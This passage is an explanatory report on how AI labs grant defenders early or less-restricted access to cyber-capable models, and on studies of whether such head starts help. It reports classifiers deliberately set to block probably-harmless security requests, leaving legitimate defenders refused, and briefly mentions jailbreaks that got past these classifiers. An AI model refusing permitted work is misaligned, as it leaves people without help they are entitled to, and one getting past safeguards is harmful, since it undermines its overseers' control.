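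OpenAI also gave Daybreak members early access to a general model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, before its broad release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A week later, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the public version, which does not give every user all of Astra's cyber capabilities. The members' head start was short, so most of their advantage lies in the cyber capabilities missing from the version available to every user.

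To join either tier, applicants verify their identity, secure their accounts and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since 1 September, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI monitors use, and with GPT-6 Cyber it has added more identity checks and monitors high-risk requests more closely.

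Monitoring poses a risk to defenders, whose sessions may contain secrets about their own weaknesses. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

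### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic took another approach to loosening safeguards by releasing one underlying model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer. This let everyone use most of the model's abilities while limiting its most dangerous cyber skills to vetted users.

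Much of the separation depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the request goes to the older and weaker Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

Classifiers sometimes mistake harmful requests for safe ones. To make this rarer, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to chain several exploits together, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in some code, which could come from an attacker or a defender. The margin extends the block to requests that carry only a small chance of harm, so only those that look very clearly safe get through.

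Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier release, knowing this would frustrate users. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be routed away from Fable 5.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches a task inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Amazon researchers found a bypass of this kind, which led to the suspension of both models in June. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

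Because of the margin, Fable 5 could write a new booking page for the appointment-book company but might not check whether the page is safe. That question could go to Opus 4.8 instead. Developers without a security team are especially likely to run into this, because they may not know of a programme that lifts the block. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

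The split also makes vetted users' advantage over attackers depend on Fable 5's safeguards holding. In April the public could not use Mythos Preview at all, but since June it has had the same underlying model as Glasswing's members. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, though by the end of June it had found no technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour in Fable 5.

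Later models in the two lines show how narrow the restriction is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that comes from the safeguards. The page also helps separate the value of a stronger model from the value of fewer refusals. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 81.3%. A team with only the unrestricted Opus would therefore have most, but not all, of Mythos 5.2's capability on this test.

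### Anthropic opens applications

Anthropic's second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, was for defenders whom its classifiers blocked. It began in April, was free and accepted applications. It covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which the public could already use, so members got fewer refusals but no stronger model. Approval could be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

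On 6 October Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models to each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Up to 75 |
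| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

Defense Access would suit the appointment-book company. An administrator would submit its legal name, address and registration number, describe the team's work, and confirm that staff log in with more than a password. At least every seven days, the company would also have to replace the keys that let its programs use the model. From 15 December, it would have to use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If approved, the company could use a Mythos model six months after the first Glasswing partners could.

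To write exploits or attack its booking site, the team would need Red Team Access, which is much harder to get. Anthropic asks for background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also name its leader and prove that the company has an established security programme, for instance with a recognised security certificate or a scheme that has paid people to report flaws for at least a year. It must show its skill through professional certificates, published work or a past test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Four people at a small company might well do this work without being able to document it. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

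Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without needing new approval for current models.

All three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to watch for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. The classifiers may still block work that a member's tier allows.

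Under an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn applicants down if it cannot confirm who they are or judges that their main business is not defence. It also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, but applicants can read them, whereas the White House has not provided comparable criteria to organisations that want to become trusted partners.

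### Access through a security product

Many organisations will never apply for a model because they buy their security from someone else. OpenAI's normal terms would prevent a security vendor from passing its access on to them, so OpenAI created the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The 30 or so partners that got the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June belonged to this program. A vendor applies, and if OpenAI likes the proposal, its engineers help to build and test the product, including its safeguards, before launch. In August, OpenAI expanded the program to put its models into products and services that defenders already use, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

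Anthropic made a similar move on 21 August, when it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which searches a customer's own code and suggests patches for a person to approve. It also started working with other security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic justifies this approach in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) by arguing that the greatest danger comes from letting someone give the model instructions directly, and that a customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less chance to misuse the model.

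With a Claude Enterprise subscription, the appointment-book company could have had Mythos 5 search its code more than six weeks before it could apply to use a Mythos model directly. It would have received a list of flaws and fixes, but could not have asked Mythos to write an exploit to test a doubtful finding.

A security firm in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs separate approval to use Claude on a client's systems. The firm's own staff must review the results, and the client must never see the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that customers cannot steer, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

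### Small group or broad access?

On 2 June, Anthropic defended limiting access to a small group, writing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. Such safeguards would have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Those on Fable 5, released a week later, were strong enough but not precise enough.

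Anthropic never presented the small group as a lasting arrangement. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A group of 200 is a tiny fraction of that number, so the case for starting small depends on how much its members can do to protect everyone else.

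OpenAI argues that because every organisation depends on software, frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." It expected cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and defenders who have to wait for an invitation may still lack access by then. Checking identity and purpose lets a lab admit many more people without judging how important each one is. In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion to help defenders of essential services. On its *Daybreak* page, it offers subsidised access over six months and invites local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others to register their interest.

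In practice, OpenAI's criteria are less objective than an identity check. They include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a judgement much like the one Anthropic made when it chose partners for Glasswing. OpenAI has also given the widest access to models that the public already had. With stronger models, it too started with a small group, giving the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners and GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers. Anthropic, meanwhile, now lets an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription apply for Mythos 5.2, though only for defensive tasks.

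Both labs also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios observes that selective access lets them keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers and still earn money from them. Broader access can bring in more customers, but the labs can charge more for a restricted model. Mythos 5.2, which any approved defender can use, starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview when only Glasswing's members could use it.

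## Why would a head start help defenders?

Defenders need a head start because they have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a software maker has to find the same flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, release it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, the attacker may still finish first.

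*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this argument as a mathematical game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by deciding when the other two get its new model, and they then compete with the models they have. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and the others respond.

### The rules of the game

The lab can choose public release, which gives both sides the new model at once; early release, which gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker a set number of rounds later; or an embargo, which gives it to neither. A player without the new model uses the previous one.

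The defender and the attacker then race over up to three software flaws. In each round, each player can attempt one step on one flaw. The player's model determines the chance of success, and a player who fails can try again in the next round.

- **The defender** must detect the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds.
- **The attacker** must detect the flaw and build an exploit, and can then strike in every remaining round. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also work back from it to an exploit, even without having detected the flaw.

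Each strike does less damage as more machines get the patch:

damage per strike = d × (1 − h)

Here d is the damage a strike does when no machine has the patch, and h is the share of machines that have it. That share grows steadily after the patch ships:

h = min(1, ρ × rounds since the patch shipped)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of machines that install the patch in each round, and "min" caps the total at 1, meaning every machine. In the game, ρ is the same whichever model the defender has, because a model that writes patches faster doesn't make users restart their computers.

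The attacker wants the most total damage and the defender wants the least. Landolt and colleagues solve this race by working backwards from the last round, and then compare the lab's options. They assume that the lab wants the highest possible value of:

defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds the lab withholds the model from the attacker)

Welfare is the total damage counted as a negative number, minus a small charge for each step that the defender attempts.

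### A worked example

To illustrate the race, suppose the hypothetical appointment-book company's software has one flaw, and an attack does one unit of damage when no dental practice has the patch. A quarter of the practices install the patch in each round after it ships. For simplicity, every step takes its average time, which is one round if it always succeeds, two if it succeeds half the time and four if it succeeds a quarter of the time. Shipping the patch takes one round.

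If both sides succeed half the time, the attacker has an exploit after four rounds and the company ships its patch in round seven. The attacker does one unit of damage in each of rounds five, six and seven. The next three strikes do 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 units as the patch spreads, and after that every practice is safe. The total damage is 4.5 units.

| How often each side's steps succeed | Exploit ready after round | Patch ships in round | Total damage |
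|---|---|---|---|
| Both half the time | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Both always | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Company always, attacker half the time | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Company always, attacker a quarter of the time | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| As in the row above, but the attacker also studies the patch and succeeds half the time | 6 | 4 | 0.25 |

If the company and the attacker both get the upgrade from "half the time" to "always", the damage falls by only one unit, because the company finishes three rounds sooner but the attacker also finishes two rounds sooner. If only the company gets the upgrade, the damage falls by three units, because the patch is out before the first strike. If the attacker's model is weaker still, every practice has the patch by the time the exploit is ready.

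The bottom row shows that a patch also helps attackers. The attacker studies it in rounds five and six and strikes once, in round seven, when a quarter of the practices are still exposed.

The table's zero comes from using average times. In the full game, chance decides each attempt, so a lucky attacker sometimes finishes early. The expected damage in the five cases is then about 4.6, 3.5, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.9 units. A head start still prevents most of the damage, but not all of it.

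Slow installation also makes a head start less valuable. If the practices took nine rounds to install the patch instead of four, the first three totals in the table would each rise by 2.5. The company that always succeeds would then suffer 4 units of damage when facing an attacker who succeeds half the time, more than the 3.5 units it would suffer with no head start and practices that installed the patch in four rounds.

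### Early release of Mythos Preview

Landolt and colleagues apply the game to real models over 48 rounds, each representing a week. They base ρ on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw, so about 11% of machines get the patch each week. An AI model simulating a panel of experts estimated the success rates for five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

When the lab moves from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and there are two flaws, it does best by giving defenders the new model 24 weeks before attackers. Compared with public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, roughly the damage from three and a half strikes on unprotected machines, and cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

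Early release beats an embargo for a different reason. Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, so it loses 1.2 units with a 24-week head start and 2.4 units with a 48-week embargo. The embargo also gives defenders no advantage, because it leaves both sides with Opus 4.6.

The 24-week estimate is much less certain than the finding that some early release is best. There are no public data on what a week's delay costs a lab, and the higher that cost, the shorter the best head start. But some early release was still best at every cost that Landolt and colleagues examined for this step. They also randomly varied the estimated success rates 150 times for each pair of successive models. Early release was best in at least 80% of these trials for every pair, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

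One result suggests that the game overstates the case for a head start. The average gain in welfare was largest for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini, where the typical best head start was 25 weeks. OpenAI released both models to the public, and neither was close to Mythos Preview in hacking skill. The best delay in the game is long because the attacker gets all of its skill from AI models and strikes whenever it can. Human attackers who were already skilled would have gained less from o4-mini, so withholding it from them would have prevented less damage.

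### When both sides get the same upgrade

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders' welfare depends on how far their model is ahead of the attacker's, and that a better model for both sides doesn't help and can hurt. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. This slight improvement may not mean less damage, because each attempt a defender makes also lowers welfare, and a faster defender makes fewer attempts. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47.

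In the worked example, by contrast, the shared upgrade helped a little. The results differ because of the game's time limit and its estimates of how much each skill improved.

The time limit makes weak models look safer than they are. If the worked example stopped after six rounds, the damage would be 2 units when both sides succeed half the time and 3.25 units when both always succeed. Upgrading the models would seem harmful, but only because the slower race would end with the flaw still unpatched and the attacker still striking.

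The AI panel's estimates also favour the attacker. In the worked example, every step improves by the same factor. But the panel estimated that the weekly chance of building an exploit rose more than sixfold, from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview, while the chances of building and testing a patch each rose about threefold. These estimates imply the following average times for a single flaw, if the attacker does not work from the patch.

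| Model that both sides use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

With the two oldest models, the defender ships before the attacker is ready on average, contrary to what Landolt and colleagues say, even though the defender has two more steps to complete. The attacker moves ahead only as models get better at building exploits.

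The time limit matters most for GPT-4o, since an average attacker needs 39 of the 48 weeks to get ready. It matters much less for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where both sides usually finish well within the limit. In that step, a shared upgrade fails to help defenders mainly because skills improve unevenly. The attacker's average lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three.

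A shared upgrade could help defenders if later models improve patching more than exploitation. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives another reason why it might. In its model, attackers and defenders both invest more in looking for undiscovered flaws. This first favours attackers, who exploit the flaws that defenders have missed, but later favours defenders, who eventually find almost all of them.

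Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. On average, the attacker finds 0.9 flaws that the defender misses if that probability is 10%, 2.5 if it is 50%, and 0.9 again if it is 90%. A head start would be most valuable near 50%, when each side finds many flaws that the other misses. Landolt and colleagues' game can't show the improvement above 50% well, because it covers at most three flaws and measures how quickly each side deals with them.

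### How much rests on the assumptions?

The estimated success rates are a weak point. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Here GPT-5.1 played all five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Lorenz and Fritz, who both also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*, developed this version of the method in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). The panels in that paper predicted how AI systems would score on three cybersecurity tests, with average errors of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points for the two frontier models they tried.

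That is good accuracy, but the panels were predicting test scores, which can be checked, unlike the weekly chance of building an exploit. On one test, they erred most when predicting the score of a system stronger than any they had been shown. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz also found that, after discussion, the choice of AI model affected the estimates far more than the choice of role. The random trials in *The Oracle's Gambit* use the disagreement between roles on a single model, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

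Some of the estimates look too low. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, which would take more than three weeks on average. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the model needed only hours, although conditions were easier than in a real attack. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate affects their results less than any other rate. In the worked example, an attacker who always turned the patch into an exploit would do 0.75 units of damage instead of 0.25.

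The estimates for defenders may be too optimistic. They imply that the average time from detecting a flaw to shipping its patch falls from about 20 weeks with GPT-4o to seven with Mythos Preview. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a change in a sample of 1,417 publicly recorded cases from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many of these software makers may not have used the best models, and Google fixed flaws in Chrome faster when the report credited an AI system. But a company with a model that can write patches quickly may still be slow to ship them.

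The records don't show faster attacks either. Among flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers aren't yet using AI at scale. If attackers aren't, most of the danger described by the game is still to come.

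The game also has a single defender, who finds the flaw, writes the patch and suffers the damage. Landolt and colleagues leave differences between defenders for future work. In reality, the appointment-book company writes the patch, and the dental practices suffer if they don't install it. A head start for the company does little for a practice that never installs its updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated defences, points out that favourable predictions for defence assume that companies will invest in it.

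Three flaws are also far fewer than a large software maker has to handle. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead models repairs as a queue, in which reports arrive continually and staff can handle only a limited number. If a team can fix ten flaws a week and AI raises the number of reports from eight to 15, its backlog grows by five every week. The team also gets worse at deciding what to fix first. A model that is better at finding flaws might then add to the backlog without making users any safer. A model that checks reports and writes patches would help more. Similarly, in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's skill at building and testing patches had the most influence on both attacks and welfare.

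Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender can see how far the attacker has got. The defender can then decide which flaw to work on and when to ship a patch, since shipping too early could speed up the attacker. Real defenders usually learn of an exploit only after someone has used it. Landolt and colleagues accept that their assumption makes defence look stronger than it is, but argue that early release would still help because its benefit comes from the better model. In the worked example, the company knows nothing about the attacker and still gains from a head start, which supports their argument.

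The assumption that nothing leaks is harder to justify. The attacker in the game must use the older model until the lab's chosen date, and cannot steal the new one, get around its safeguards or find an equally good model elsewhere. In the worked example, if the attacker who succeeds a quarter of the time gets the company's better model after two rounds, the damage rises from zero to 1.5 units, which is still less than half the damage under public release. A leak after eight rounds would do no harm, because every practice would already have the patch. A short head start can therefore be worth having if defenders use it straight away, but after a leak they no longer have a head start on new flaws.

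Finally, the lab in the game gives defenders' losses as much weight as its own costs. If it gave those losses only a third as much weight, the 24-week head start would be worth 1.16 units to it and cost 1.2, so it would prefer immediate public release to waiting 24 weeks, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile. If it ignored the losses, it would release the model at once. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could choose a shorter head start than society needs.

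The opposite is also possible, because a real lab can sell early access and may profit from keeping the group small. The game leaves out this income and models the lab as a referee that does no harm itself. It therefore supports early access as a way to keep defenders ahead of outside attackers, but it doesn't cover the lab's own lead over everyone else.

### Keeping a flaw secret or keeping a model back

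The idea that a limited delay can protect people predates frontier AI. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that knows about a software flaw and decides how long to keep it secret while the software maker works on a patch. In this model, the best policy is to set a deadline long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to discourage it from delaying, rather than to publish immediately or keep the flaw secret permanently.

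Landolt and colleagues argue that this approach works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the software maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out the flaw from it. AI makes each of these conditions less likely to hold.

Evidence on the second condition is beginning to appear. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people independently find only about 5.7% of secret zero-days in a given year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks of one another. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. One case doesn't establish a new rate, but some experienced defenders no longer rely on secrecy for flaws found with AI. Linux maintainers now ask people who find one to treat it as already public.

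Making flaws easier to find also strengthens the case for disclosing them. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, modelled software makers, users and a hacker, and found that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days easily. An announcement reveals little to a hacker who would probably have found the flaw anyway, and it gives users a reason to update. Disclosure does more harm if the hacker would otherwise have found nothing. As AI makes searching easier, keeping flaws secret protects users less, and defenders benefit more from having a better model than the attacker has.

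Early access is meant to give defenders an advantage in capability instead of an advantage in information. Older theories of disclosure mostly took the chance of finding a flaw as given, but Project Glasswing changed that chance for a known group of companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this change to test the effect and found that a smaller share of those companies' flaws were already being exploited when they were disclosed.

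In *The Oracle's Gambit*, defenders work as fast as they can for however long the lab gives them. But the older model by Arora, Telang and Xu assumes that a software maker with more time may take longer to finish. If that is right, a lab that offers early access without an end date could lose part of the benefit. It could reduce that risk by telling defenders from the start when everyone else will get the AI model.

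## What happened at the firms that had early access?

Firms that got Claude Mythos Preview early published more than twice as many flaws in their own software as they otherwise would have, and many of the extra flaws were serious. Whether their customers became safer is less clear, because attackers exploited about as many of the firms' flaws as before. The most detailed evidence comes from Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, who compared members of Project Glasswing with companies that could not get the model.

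### How the comparison works

AI tools were improving everywhere in 2026, so software makers might have found more flaws after the launch even without Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore needed a comparison group of companies that went through the same months without it. Chinese firms were suitable because Anthropic had barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from all its models in September 2025, seven months before the launch.

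The 13 firms with access, all large US organisations, are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Mosk counted the flaws each firm published from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Nearly all of these flaws have a standard identifier (a CVE) and a public record of the affected product, the date and often the finder.

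The US firms averaged 29 published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 116 after it, about four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. If the US firms' output would also have risen 23% without the model, early access multiplied their output by about 3.2. This method, called difference-in-differences, counts only the growth beyond the comparison group's as the effect of early access.

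Mosk's main estimate is lower because it gives every firm similar weight, which stops Google and Microsoft from dominating the result. By this estimate, firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have without it, or about 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 firms, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range is about 40% to 240%. But it doesn't depend on any single firm, since leaving out any one of the 13 still gives a rise of 100% to 140%.

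The firms' own figures vary widely.

| Firm | Access at launch | Flaws per month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Yes | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Yes | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| TOTOLINK | Barred | 23 | 72 | 41 |
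| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Apple's output barely changed until June, and the Linux Foundation's soon fell back close to its old level. Oracle's rose about 26-fold, although it was not a launch partner. Oracle may have joined in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations without naming them.

### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

The launch partners are much larger than the Chinese firms, and Anthropic did not pick them at random, so they might have pulled ahead in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. Mosk found few signs of this. The two groups did not clearly diverge until March, when the launch partners were already using the model. Mosk also applied the same method as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. When the comparison includes only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the rise is about 90% instead of 120%.

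Chinese law is another possible source of error. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had become stricter after the launch, the Chinese figures would have fallen and early access would have looked more effective than it was. But Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46. The share that independent bodies published, which does not depend on the firms' cooperation, stayed at just over 60%. These checks can't detect flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

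Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to them, the rise was only about 40%, and the evidence for it is weaker. This comparison stops in May, before the June expansion, so it covers only the first two months of access. In the comparison with Chinese firms, the effect was also small in those months and grew later.

Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 further organisations at the launch, and it names one of the 26 companies, the internet company Cloudflare, among the partners that used it in the first month. If others of the 26 also had the model, the 40% is an underestimate, and the true effect of Mythos Preview on a large Western firm could be well above it. But the evidence for a doubling depends on the comparison with China.

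That comparison also measures the advantage over firms with weaker AI rather than no AI, since Chinese companies could use Chinese models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

### More serious flaws, and no slower repairs

Mosk found that the largest increase in published flaws was among high-impact ones, which rose by about 150%, or about 23 more per firm each month. This category is broad, covering any flaw whose potential damage is above the median for all published flaws. The number of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled.

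The model also helped find harder flaws. AI systems are good at finding memory errors because these errors crash the program, which confirms the find. But discoveries of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, increased by about as much as discoveries of memory errors.

The firms do not appear to have been clearing out a backlog of old, unpublished reports. If they had been, many of the newly published flaws would have had identifiers reserved long before. Instead, the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

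Finding more flaws could still have overwhelmed the engineers who fix them. To test this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it told a company about a flaw and when the fix came out. The Glasswing firms' fixes did not slow down relative to other companies', and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions package software for users, and their security teams had no access to the model. They also passed on the Glasswing firms' fixes as quickly as before, usually within a day.

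These measures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and published, so they would miss a backlog. They also stop when a patch is released, and Mosk has no data on whether a hospital or dental practice then installed it.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Publishing more flaws also gives attackers more information to use. Mosk calculated the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers had exploited, using two public catalogues of known exploited flaws.

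| When attackers exploited the flaw | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of publication | Down 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Within three months of publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| By the day of publication (a zero-day) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

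The zero-day share fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the others. Mosk calls the overall decline suggestive rather than established, because exploitation is rare and only 13 firms had access. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak because it includes only eight flaws at those firms that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

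Even a real decline in the share of flaws exploited wouldn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9% even though no attacks are prevented.

This is close to what happened. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. The estimated change relative to the large non-Chinese firms is consistent with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly two-fifths.

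Early access may have helped even if the number of exploited flaws stayed constant. Attackers might have found some of the extra flaws themselves, and exploitation would then have risen if the firms had not fixed them first. But if attackers would never have used those flaws, finding them only made the percentages look better.

To distinguish these possibilities, Mosk first compared flaws of the same type and severity, so that an increase in minor flaws could not explain the falling share. Mosk then checked a public scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days, and found that the newly published flaws scored about as high as earlier ones. If attackers had treated them alike, the number of exploited flaws should have risen with the number published, but it did not. This is some evidence that publishing more flaws did no harm, and weaker evidence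 that the extra flaws were dangerous, because early scores depend mostly on a flaw's characteristics and not on what attackers do with it.

Neither check fixes a more basic problem with the zero-day share. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone has detected an attack, whereas a model can find flaws by reading code. Adding many flaws found this way lowers the share almost automatically, even if the number of zero-days stays the same. A fall in that number would be the clearest sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, but Mosk found no such fall.

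Such a fall might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the April-to-September zero-days before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. For now, the study gives good reason to think the firms removed flaws attackers weren't using, but it doesn't show that this stopped attacks.

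It does weaken the fear that many more disclosures would arm criminals. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not increase. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited time and picking the most rewarding targets. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) similarly counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers are known to have exploited. Both results come from a period when attackers had weaker models than the Glasswing firms, and better models would let attackers exploit more flaws.

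### Where outside researchers went

Large software makers have long relied on outside researchers to find flaws in their products. Many of these researchers work alone and earn bug bounties, which companies pay for each valid report. They did not get Mythos Preview, so after the launch they were competing with company teams that had it. An outsider can't earn a bounty for a flaw that the company's own team has already found.

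Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have changed targets instead of giving up.

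Early access could also benefit companies that never got the model, because when a browser maker searches its own code with Mythos Preview, a skilled outsider may move on to a smaller company's product. But the effect per person is small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code had each been finding about one flaw a year there, and after the decline they each found about one fewer every two years. The estimates also have wide ranges, from 7% to 80% for the decline, and part of the decline may continue a gradual shift that began in 2025.

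The Glasswing firms published about three times as many flaws found by outsiders as before, mostly by people who had no credits in 2024. Mosk doesn't identify what brought in these newcomers. Better public AI tools are a plausible reason, because they let people with less experience find flaws that once required an expert.

### What the partners reported

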